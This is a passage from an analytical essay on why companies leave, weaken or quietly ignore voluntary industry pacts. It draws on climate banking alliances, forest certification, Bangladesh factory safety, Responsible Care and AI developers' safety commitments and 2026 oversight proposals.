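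The first serious threats came in 2022. The alliance belonged to an umbrella group, the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, whose members had to meet the criteria of the UN-backed Race to Zero campaign. That June the campaign tightened its criteria on phasing out fossil fuels, and its guidance ruled out support for new coal projects. In September the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America were among the banks considering leaving, because they feared legal liability for promises that outsiders could make stricter. Race to Zero softened its wording on coal. In October the umbrella group stopped requiring its alliances to work with the campaign, and the three banks stayed.

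GLS, a small German bank that avoids fossil fuels, was not content with the result. It left in early 2023 because other members were still financing new fossil fuel projects. Its departure fits Hirschman's warning about the members who care most, but the bank was too small for its exit to force a change.

The large departures began in December 2024, the month after Trump won the American presidential election. Goldman Sachs left first, and by 7 January the six largest American banks had all gone. Canada's largest banks followed that month, and several Japanese banks left in March. The alliance's remaining members then voted in April 2025 to loosen the terms. Members could now align their targets with limiting global warming to well below 2°C rather than 1.5°C. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) describes the resulting guidance as more flexible. The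 Dutch bank Triodos left in protest.

The looser terms did not stop the larger banks from leaving. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS followed in August. At the end of that month the alliance suspended its work and asked members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance. Its steering group called this model the most appropriate, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN finance programme that hosted the alliance. On 3 October the alliance announced that members had agreed, and it stopped operating immediately. Its guidance stayed available to any bank.

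The concession of 2022 may have worked for a while. All three banks named in the Financial Times report remained for more than two years, although they might have stayed anyway. Leaving a climate pact in 2022, under a president who supported climate action, could have drawn more criticism than it did in 2025.

The concession of April 2025 has a weaker record. It came after the American and Canadian banks had left, and none of the six American banks returned. Three of Europe's largest banks left within the next four months. More than a hundred banks, most of them smaller, stayed until the final vote. Some may have valued the looser terms, but banks in countries where nobody was attacking the alliance had little reason to leave under the old terms either. The only effect that is easy to identify is that Triodos, which had wanted stricter terms, left.

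### Why the banks left

Three explanations are plausible, and they lead to different expectations about when banks would leave and what they would do next.

| Main reason for leaving | When a bank would leave | What it would do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and political pressure | When officials hostile to the pact gain power over it | Keep its own climate targets, unless officials attack those as well |
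| Free riding, or profiting from others' restraint | When the pact blocks profitable lending | Drop its targets and lend to clients that other members turn away |
| Doubts about the pact | When it learns that the pact is ineffective or badly designed | Explain the flaw and support something better |

The timing of the exits fits political pressure best. In October 2022, the attorneys general of nineteen American states began investigating the six largest banks over their membership, and Republicans in Congress later accused climate alliances of acting as cartels. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) mentions lawmakers' allegations that membership broke antitrust rules. Singapore Law Watch (2025) attributes the first big departures to fear of antitrust suits and says that departures accelerated after Trump took office. The exits began in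 the United States and spread to Canada before reaching other countries (ESG Dive, 2025).

Leaving also brought some banks a quick reward. In January 2025 the attorney general of Texas ended reviews of several large banks that had left the alliance. Those reviews could have cost them business selling the state's public bonds. This makes it hard to separate the effect of antitrust law from that of politics. An accusation could be expensive for the banks even if it failed in court, because the officials making it controlled business that the banks wanted.

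Free riding explains the timing less well. Oil prices were much higher in 2022, when lending to oil companies should have been especially tempting, but the banks that complained that year stayed. Still, a bank that had always wanted to drop its restraint might have waited until it could blame politics, so the banks' later behaviour is better evidence than when they left.

*US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, published by the campaign group Sierra Club in March 2025, reported that Wells Fargo had dropped both its 2050 net-zero goal and its interim 2030 targets. The other five large American banks had kept theirs. Wells Fargo therefore looks more like a free rider, or like a bank under pressure over its targets as well as its membership. The other five behaved as one would expect of banks that wanted to escape the pact's legal risk. But Sierra Club also judged their targets too weak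 to meet global climate goals, so keeping them may not have required much restraint. The charge of free riding is weaker still if the pledges had little effect while they were in force, as some studies of bank lending suggest.

Lending would show more than targets do, but total lending to oil companies also moves with oil prices and interest rates. A fair test would compare loans to the same borrowers from banks that left and banks that stayed, before and after the exits. The alliance closed only ten months after the first large American bank left, which leaves a short period for comparing the two groups, and many loans made in that time would have come from earlier agreements.

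Doubts about the pact best explain why GLS and Triodos left, since both objected to its weakness and had no fossil fuel business to protect. Barclays, by contrast, said it left because most global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. In the six-firm example, staying in a pact also stopped being worthwhile once too few others remained. A bank could leave for this reason even if it had not disliked the original terms.

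The exits may also have influenced one another less than their order suggests. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that clusters of withdrawals by states often come from a common upheaval and that contagion is not the norm. Trump's election could have led each of the six American banks to leave independently, but it explains less convincingly why a European bank left eight months later, after the alliance had already lost most of its largest members.

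These explanations help explain why the terms changed as they did. In 2022 the banks objected to outsiders being able to tighten their promises, and the umbrella group removed that power. In 2025 the main accusation was that competing banks should not be making climate agreements together at all. Changing the temperature goal from 1.5°C to well below 2°C did not address that accusation, but replacing membership with guidance did, because each bank could then decide alone whether to follow it. By then, however, the pact no longer existed.

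The alliance also resembles the exception in the research on states, where founders' departures raise the risk that an organisation will die. Bank of America, Citigroup and HSBC were founding members of the alliance. A similar group for asset managers survived by giving up the commitment that had been its purpose. It suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it announced that it would no longer ask members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050, as Bloomberg Government's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reported.

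### Shell and the oil and gas standard

The Science Based Targets initiative checks whether companies' climate targets are consistent with climate science. It spent years developing a standard for oil and gas companies, with advice from a group that included some of them. Shell, Norway's Aker BP and Canada's Enbridge all left the group between late 2024 and July 2025, according to documents seen by the Financial Times and described in Business Recorder's *Global oil and gas emissions standard put on pause*.

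The draft would have required companies to stop developing new oil and gas fields by the end of 2027 or when they submitted a climate plan to the initiative, whichever came first. For a company that depends on replacing exhausted fields, this was close to a requirement to shrink. In a statement quoted by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, Shell said it had worked with the initiative since 2019 and left because the draft did not reflect its feedback.

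By July 2025 the initiative had paused the standard. It said that the "sole reason" was the amount of work still needed, and it denied any link with the departures, as EHN's *Shell's exit halts effort to set global oil and gas emissions standard* also notes. The denial is plausible, because the initiative was also revising its general rules for companies, having proposed new ones in March, and its staff had other work to do. But a standard for oil companies is less useful if the largest ones refuse to adopt it, and the initiative may have seen less point in finishing it once they had left. The order of events alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

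Shell and the others broke no promise by leaving, because the rule they had advised on did not yet exist. Nor was any competitor already holding back new fields in reliance on them. Their departure was therefore informative rather than defection. Observers learned that at least three companies would not accept a deadline for ending new fields, whatever they had said about supporting a standard in general.

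They also had an unusually comfortable alternative because the standard was still a draft. If enough of a draft's intended users leave, it may never take effect and they can carry on as before, whereas a pact already in force can continue without a member that leaves. The initiative had stopped approving oil and gas companies' targets in 2022, and Shell had managed without its approval since then.

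Unlike the banking alliance, the initiative did not publish a weaker version to win the companies back. The pause meant it could still return to the ban on new fields later. But in the meantime oil companies had no standard from it to meet, so its refusal to compromise would protect the climate only if a later standard or a government imposed the ban.

### Repairing a pact or emptying it

The postal dispute and the banking alliance both involved powerful members and real concessions, but the results were different. After the postal agreement, the United States stayed in the Union and still had to deliver other countries' mail under common rules. The change also dealt with a distortion that other members had complained about. After the banking concessions, members had promised less, and the largest of them left anyway.

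One way to judge a demand is by what the pact would still require of the member making it. Suppose an AI developer threatens to leave unless the testing period falls from 60 days to 20, and shows that a new method finds the same faults in 20 days. Granting the demand makes the pact easier to meet without weakening it, and the other developers benefit too. If the company has no such evidence and just has a model ready to sell, the same concession removes 40 days of protection. The others can also ask for something in return, such as a year's notice before any future exit. A company that plans to stay loses little by agreeing, while one that intends to leave soon will probably refuse.

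Concessions on terms should also come while the members they are meant to keep are still in the pact. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend that organisations review all members' grievances at regular intervals rather than answer each demand as it arrives. In a pact, such a review would bring out opposing demands together, so members could see whether satisfying Wells Fargo would mean losing Triodos. Dissatisfied members would also have less need to threaten to leave, because they would know when they could next seek a change.

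A review would not have removed the banks' political problem, though, and signatories of the White House Accord could face a similar one. If a developer threatens to leave because meetings with competitors expose it to antitrust suits, it needs legal protection that only the government can provide, such as the waiver Amodei requested. The other five cannot protect it by relaxing the safety controls.

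## Leaving to build a rival standard

A company that cannot get the terms it wants from a pact can help write a rival standard. In the exit and voice game, a member's threat to leave depends on how well it would do outside, and a rival standard lets it leave and still call itself responsible. The remaining members also lose more than they would from a simple resignation, because customers and governments may begin to accept the rival's label instead of theirs.

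Julia Morse and Robert Keohane (2014) described the same behaviour among states in *Contested Multilateralism*. A coalition that dislikes an international institution complains and threatens to leave while also using another institution, either an existing one or one it creates. Germany, Denmark and Spain, for example, thought the International Energy Agency gave too little attention to renewable power, and in 2009 they led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency. They stayed in the older agency, so they could press it from inside while the new one competed with it.

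Companies follow a similar path. Some dislike a standard, or the prospect of one, and write an alternative that is stricter or, more often, cheaper to meet. The alternative has little value until a large buyer accepts it or a government refers to it. After that, the two standards may converge, coexist for decades, or compete until one displaces the other. The founders may never have joined the original standard, since a company that refused it has just as much reason to want another.

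A rival standard also tells observers more than a resignation does. They can compare the two texts and see which requirements the founders removed.

### Two labels for wood

Environmental groups tried for several years to persuade governments to protect forests through trade rules or a treaty. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro ended without a binding forest agreement, and the following year WWF and other groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) with timber traders and representatives of forest communities. Its environmental, social and economic members hold equal shares of the vote, and independent certifiers inspect the forests.

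The American Forest & Paper Association, the trade body for large US timber and paper companies, responded in 1994 with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). It made compliance a condition of membership, but at first companies reported their own progress and no outsider had to check it. The association had not left the FSC. Most of its members had never joined and did not want environmental groups to vote on how they managed their land.

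In *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, the sociologist Christine Overdevest (2010) found that competition between the Forest Stewardship Council and the industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) raised standards rather than lowering them. Environmental groups kept publishing comparisons of the two programmes, and the industry had to explain each gap or close it. Over roughly a decade, SFI added outside audits, gave control of its standard to a board that included people from outside the industry, and eventually separated from the industry's trade association.

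SFI could probably have ignored those comparisons if buyers had not cared about certification. But in 1999 Home Depot, under pressure from campaigners, promised to favour certified wood, and other retailers made similar promises. A company whose label compared poorly therefore risked losing orders.

Overdevest's evidence is mainly about rules, which may improve faster than forests do. Later research by Devin Judge-Lord, Constance McDermott and Benjamin Cashore (2020) also showed that the answer depends on what researchers count, because a standard can cover more topics without making firm demands on any of them. Some of the movement also went the other way, as the FSC came to allow a label on products that mix certified wood with material meeting only minimum requirements. This made the label easier to supply and, its critics said, easier to earn.

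Neither label displaced the other. SFI now covers roughly twice as much forest in the United States and Canada as the FSC does. In 2016 the main American rating system for green buildings, which had long given credit only for FSC wood, created a way for SFI wood to earn credit too. By then SFI's standard was stronger than the one its founders wrote, but SFI had also gained recognition without accepting the FSC's way of sharing power.

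Greenpeace International, which had helped to found the FSC, made the clearest exit in this history but did not build a rival standard. It let its membership end in 2018 because it thought the label no longer reliably protected forests in countries with weak government. It kept campaigning, much as Access Now did after leaving the Partnership on AI.

### Two safety programmes in Bangladesh

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, European clothing brands including H&M and Inditex, the owner of Zara, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations. Walmart, Gap and fifteen other North American companies refused to sign, mainly because of the legal liability, and in July they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

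None of them had been a member of the Bangladesh Accord, but Gap's case was close to a withdrawal. In 2012 the company took part in talks on an earlier version of the agreement, then left the talks and announced its own programme.

| | Bangladesh Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200 | Fewer than 30 |
| Factories | About 1,600 | More than 600 |
| Role of unions | Signatories with half the seats on the steering committee | Not signatories |
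| If a company broke its promise | Unions could take it to binding arbitration | The other members could expel it |
| Share of repairs the programme reported as complete around the end of 2018 | About 90 per cent | 93 per cent |

In 2016 the unions used their power to bring arbitration cases in The Hague against two brands. They said the brands had neither made their suppliers carry out repairs nor helped pay for them. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. Workers had no comparable way to enforce an Alliance member's commitments.

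Yet the last row of the table shows no advantage for the binding agreement. Enforcement against brands may have mattered less than enforcement against factories, which both programmes carried out by stopping their members from buying from factories that refused to make repairs. Or the comparison may be unfair. Each programme reported its own figures and left out factories it had cut off. Several hundred factories supplied members of both, so a repair that one programme demanded could also count in the other's figures. The two had also agreed on common technical standards in their first year, which made it harder for the Alliance to pass a building that the Bangladesh Accord would have failed.

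The Alliance may therefore have done well partly because it operated alongside the stricter Bangladesh Accord. Nobody can observe what Walmart and Gap would have done without the Accord, but before Rana Plaza the industry had relied for years on inspections that companies arranged themselves, and those had not prevented the building's collapse.

The programmes differed more in how long they lasted. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as its members had planned. The brands and unions in the Bangladesh Accord extended their agreement, handed the inspections to a local body in 2020, and signed an international successor in 2021 that later expanded to Pakistan.

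### Leaving the Global Climate Coalition

Some companies leave a coalition because it does too little to protect the public. American industry groups and companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to prevent regulation. It questioned the science of global warming and lobbied against the treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol. BP left in 1997, the year its chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that companies should act on climate change before the science was certain. The chemical company DuPont left at about the same time, and Shell followed in 1998. Ford left in late 1999, and DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors followed within a few months.

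BP, DuPont and Shell then helped build an alternative, a business council at the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, whose members accepted that the problem was serious enough to act on. In 2000, the old coalition had to stop admitting individual companies and continue as a group of trade associations. It closed early in 2002, the year after President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and said it had served its purpose.

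The exits were therefore informative, even though the companies gave up little by leaving. BP could win praise for leaving and still benefit if the coalition blocked the treaty. BP and Shell also stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that belonged to the coalition and opposed the treaty. A company that wanted to prove it had changed its mind could have left both groups.

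BP kept its promises for a few years. In 1998 it pledged to cut emissions from its own operations to 10 per cent below their 1990 level by 2010. It set up an internal trading scheme and reached the target about eight years early, though the target excluded the fuel it sold, which causes most of the harm. DuPont cut its own emissions by more than half. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler, which left after staying had become embarrassing, sued California in 2004 to block its limits on greenhouse gases from cars. This fits the earlier argument that late exits reveal less about a company than early ones.

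BP's commitment later faded. In 2010 it left a coalition of companies that supported a national limit on American emissions. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40 per cent within ten years, then lowered the target in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. The 1997 exit was a largely reliable sign of what BP would do under Browne, but it did not mark a lasting change in the company, because later executives faced different prices and shareholders.

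### How safety frameworks spread

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements over how seriously OpenAI took safety. They were leaving a company rather than an industry pact. They then had to compete with OpenAI, so any safety practice they adopted would cost them money unless others copied it.

Their main attempt to set a norm was the scaling policy of September 2023, the first frontier safety framework. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

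Anthropic cannot take credit for all eleven. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, just before governments in Seoul persuaded sixteen companies to promise the same. Companies that published later were keeping that promise and may have paid little attention to Anthropic. But the Seoul commitments were based on something that already existed, which made them easier to draft and harder to dismiss as impractical.

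In a November 2026 essay, quoted at length in the newsletter thezvi, Amodei explains more specifically why competitors copy such practices. He wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few recruits have done so, he said, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Skilled researchers have the role here that Home Depot had in the wood market. The newsletter's writer liked the idea but pointed out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about those practices.

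His larger objection was that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, and by building more capable models it pushes them to do the same. If the standards it spreads are too weak for the models it helps bring about, the public could end up worse off even if every company copies the safest one. Supporters would reply that the others were racing anyway. The history does not settle this, because no one can observe how the industry would have developed if those researchers had stayed at OpenAI.

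A company whose example others follow can weaken industry norms as well as strengthen them. In its February 2026 policy revision, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that had more effective safeguards at a similar cost. This resembles the pressure that raised SFI's standard, except that Anthropic itself decides whether it has fallen behind. The revision also weakened some of Anthropic's promises about future models. Williams and Freund worried that companies that had followed Anthropic's lead would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its new public reports.

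Legal recognition reduces this danger. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the Australian government said in November 2026 that it would require frontier AI companies to publish and maintain safety frameworks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents. It had no draft legislation or starting date. If such a law passes, a company operating in Australia will no longer be able to leave the norm by removing its framework from its website, though it may still be able to choose undemanding terms.

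### Three proposals in 2026

Publishing a framework does not settle who checks it. Three proposals for doing so competed for attention in the second half of 2026.

In July, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led body that would vet the most capable models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and which writes and enforces rules for them. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money for an AI equivalent too, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power (CNA, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*).

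Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first hoped to build this body with the government. 李 (2026) relayed reporting by The Information in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The White House had drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

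By late September the companies were planning to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI on their own, at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers remained undefined. The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that already does some of it.

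ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products. According to Semafor, as cited in Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), he talked with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner that same week and came away with the idea for what became the White House Accord. The signing came five days after The Information described the plans for the standards authority.

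Amodei's proposal grew out of his September essay calling for slower development. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and developers, and eventually governments, to agree on a pace. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

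On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. That goes some way towards answering Sacks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready. Most of the essay was about law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the main elements, which include:

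- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent tests, with a government power to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators inside each company;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

The table shows how far each proposal had got by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main backers | What would hold a company to it | Progress |
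|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Meta and Nvidia, then the four other signatories | Its reputation; the text sets no penalties | In force on paper, with its first deadlines on 31 December |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | Planned, with candidates for its leadership but no announced launch |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Anthropic, with support for parts of it from OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk | Law, if Congress passes one | Some steps that companies took voluntarily, and an outline of legislation |

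The outline would be hard to turn into law. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* puts the Democrats at 250 or more House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November elections, and says an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Trump opposes binding rules, so a strong bill would probably need many more Republicans than now support one.

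### Rivals or complements

Hassabis's and Amodei's proposals complement each other. Hassabis endorsed the September essay and said the same concerns lay behind his own plan. Evaluators inside a company need a standard to judge it by, and the authority could write one. The authority would learn little from pre-release tests if a company had already used a dangerous model internally for months, but embedded evaluators could observe that internal use. Amodei has also written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, so he presumably regards the authority as something to build on.

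On paper, the White House Accord is compatible with the authority, since each signatory picks its own external auditor and could pick one that the authority has certified. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord while planning the authority, so they have not treated the two as alternatives. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do.

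Zuckerberg and Huang helped to stop the federal version of the standards body, then gathered support for the Accord, which asks each company to arrange its own checks. Meta had never joined the body it opposed, so it was refusing to join rather than leaving, as the American timber companies did in 1994. The Accord also won the president's signature, the most valuable recognition available, before the authority had a chief executive. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that Trump had ordered a voluntary system in June for the government to examine models before release, and that by endorsing the Accord the White House "apparently went in the other direction". Legislators who would rather not vote on AI can now point to the Accord as proof that the industry is dealing with the problem.

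The comparison with timber is limited because the standards authority is not clearly the stricter scheme. It has published no rules, and its founders would be regulating themselves. FINRA has power because American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A broker that leaves FINRA generally has to give up that business, whereas a developer that left the standards authority would lose a seat at some meetings. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports a related point from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology. She said that outside testers can find faults, but companies will not reliably change their behaviour unless someone can require them to fix those faults.

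Smaller companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The authority would decide which models count as frontier and therefore need testing. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first group but could join later if their models became capable enough. They would avoid the cost of testing at first, but they may also have no say in rules that will eventually apply to them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His agency is already investigating several of the largest developers.

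In forestry, the weaker standard improved because buyers and campaigners could compare it line by line with a stricter one. Nobody could yet compare the AI proposals that way in December 2026, because neither the Accord's minimum standards nor the authority's rules had been published. If the Accord's standards, due by 31 January 2027, refer to the authority's tests or to auditors it certifies, the two schemes will have started to merge. If Meta and Nvidia instead adopt looser standards of their own and the government accepts them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will be paying for a stricter scheme that their competitors can ignore.

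## Staying in a pact without complying

How much a company's exit from a pact changes depends on what the remaining members do. They may not be keeping the pact's promises either, in which case the company that left has only stopped pretending to keep them. Observers can miss this because they usually judge the company by the promises it has dropped.

Suppose that in the earlier example all six firms have signed the pact but only three hold back their risky models. Any firm's resignation would look the same in a newspaper, but the effect depends on which firm leaves. If it is one of the three that don't comply, nobody loses anything, because it wasn't holding back its models. The list of members also becomes more accurate, since three of the five remaining members keep the promise, instead of three of six. If one of the three compliant firms resigns and starts releasing its risky models,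 the other two lose money by continuing to hold back, so they stop too.

A company that leaves a pact openly may be more candid than many of the members that stay, but candour doesn't make its models safer. A company that stays without complying also gives critics a public promise to use against it. Its employees can quote the promise, journalists can ask about it, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a false public claim as deception.

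Observers can encourage quiet non-compliance by punishing only the companies that leave. Suppose a company would lose 2 units of goodwill by leaving openly and 5 if it were caught breaking the promise. If the chance of getting caught is one in five, it would lose 1 unit on average by staying without complying, so a company that doesn't intend to comply will stay. If the chance is one in two, the average loss is 2.5 units, and the company would do better to leave openly, or to comply if the burden of complying is equivalent to less than 2 units. Slow detection also helps a company that stays without complying, because it delays the penalty.

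### Responsible Care

The longest record of companies staying in a pact without complying comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers began a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Every member had to accept codes on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. But members assessed their own progress, and for years the association neither required outside audits nor published individual companies' results.

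Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 American plants from 1987 to 1996 using the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly after the programme started.

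That comparison doesn't show whether membership itself made a difference, because the companies that joined may have been those that found pollution hardest to cut. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, using a statistical method that accounts for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the average member was roughly three and a half years behind where it would have been without joining.

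Membership may have made things worse by giving companies an unearned good reputation, which reduced pressure from neighbours and regulators. The estimate still depends on how well the method accounted for firms' reasons for joining.

In a separate study, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that members had substantially fewer accidents than they would have had outside the programme. An explosion can destroy the owner's plant, whereas slow releases of chemicals mostly harm other people, so companies had more reason to keep their promises about accidents. A company can evidently comply with one part of a pact and neglect another, and outsiders can't tell which from its membership alone.

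In the 2000s the association began to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems, and it published more about their performance. The data in the two pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, before this change, so they can't show whether certification reduced pollution. Certification made it harder for a company to claim procedures it did not have. But it covered how a company set and checked its goals and put no limit on its releases, so a plant could pass while its pollution rose.

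A chemical company that resigned from Responsible Care in 1995 would probably have looked irresponsible, even though non-members' plants were, on average, improving faster than members' plants.

### Banks with net-zero pledges

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its largest American members in the winter of 2024–25. How much restraint they gave up by leaving depends partly on what climate pledges had changed while banks were members. *Business as Usual* (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, uses detailed lending records from 19 European countries to compare banks that made climate commitments with banks that did not, before and after the commitments.

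The banks that made pledges tended to be large and already had heavy exposure to polluting industries. Their environmental ratings rose after they pledged. They also lent less to the sectors they had marked as priorities for cutting emissions, but banks without commitments made similar cuts, so the drop in lending alone doesn't show that the pledges had an effect. Sastry and colleagues could rule out that the pledges reduced lending to firms in those sectors by more than 2.6 per cent.

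A bank might instead keep lending to a polluter and persuade it to change. If the banks were doing this, their borrowers should have become more likely to set their own climate targets, but they did not.

This doesn't prove that any bank broke its commitment, because the interim targets ran to 2030 and a bank could still meet them by acting later. The data are also European, while the first big banks to leave were American. But the study found very little restraint by other banks that a departing bank could exploit.

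### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

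OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3 per cent. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 76.7 and Microsoft 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score was a little over 50 per cent.

| What the company promised | Signatories with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
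| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks that the list names | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies did best on commitments that took little effort or helped their business. Every developer wants to advertise what its models can do, and all sixteen got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

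Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored nothing and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because even if the other five companies had each met two of the three indicators, the average would have been just under 21 per cent. The next lowest average was 34.4 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is more surprising, since a company that wants people to claim a reward has good reason to publicise it.

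A score of zero may mean only that the company published no evidence. The signatories had not agreed to make evidence of their compliance public, except by reporting on their models, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Some promises are also a poor fit for some signatories, such as the promise to protect model weights for a company that mostly uses other developers' models.

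The scores can also overstate companies' compliance. Labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92.2 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

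Asking companies directly provides only limited evidence of whether they comply. In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what specific actions they had taken under each promise. Amazon's reply (Schrantz 2025) described outside testing and watermarks in some detail. On security, it covered the encryption of customers' data but did not mention model weights. Google addressed the promise about weights by citing its general security framework and a new industry coalition, but an outsider would struggle to tell from this whether it had kept the promise.

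Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 44.6 for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's existing business fitted the promises better. If OpenAI had left at the end of 2024, observers could have checked whether it dropped any of 25 documented practices, whereas they would have had only four to check if Apple had left.

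### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the safety frameworks were due before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The best early record is a March 2025 list of twelve companies with published frameworks, compiled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It included ten of the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other six, IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI, were not on the list.

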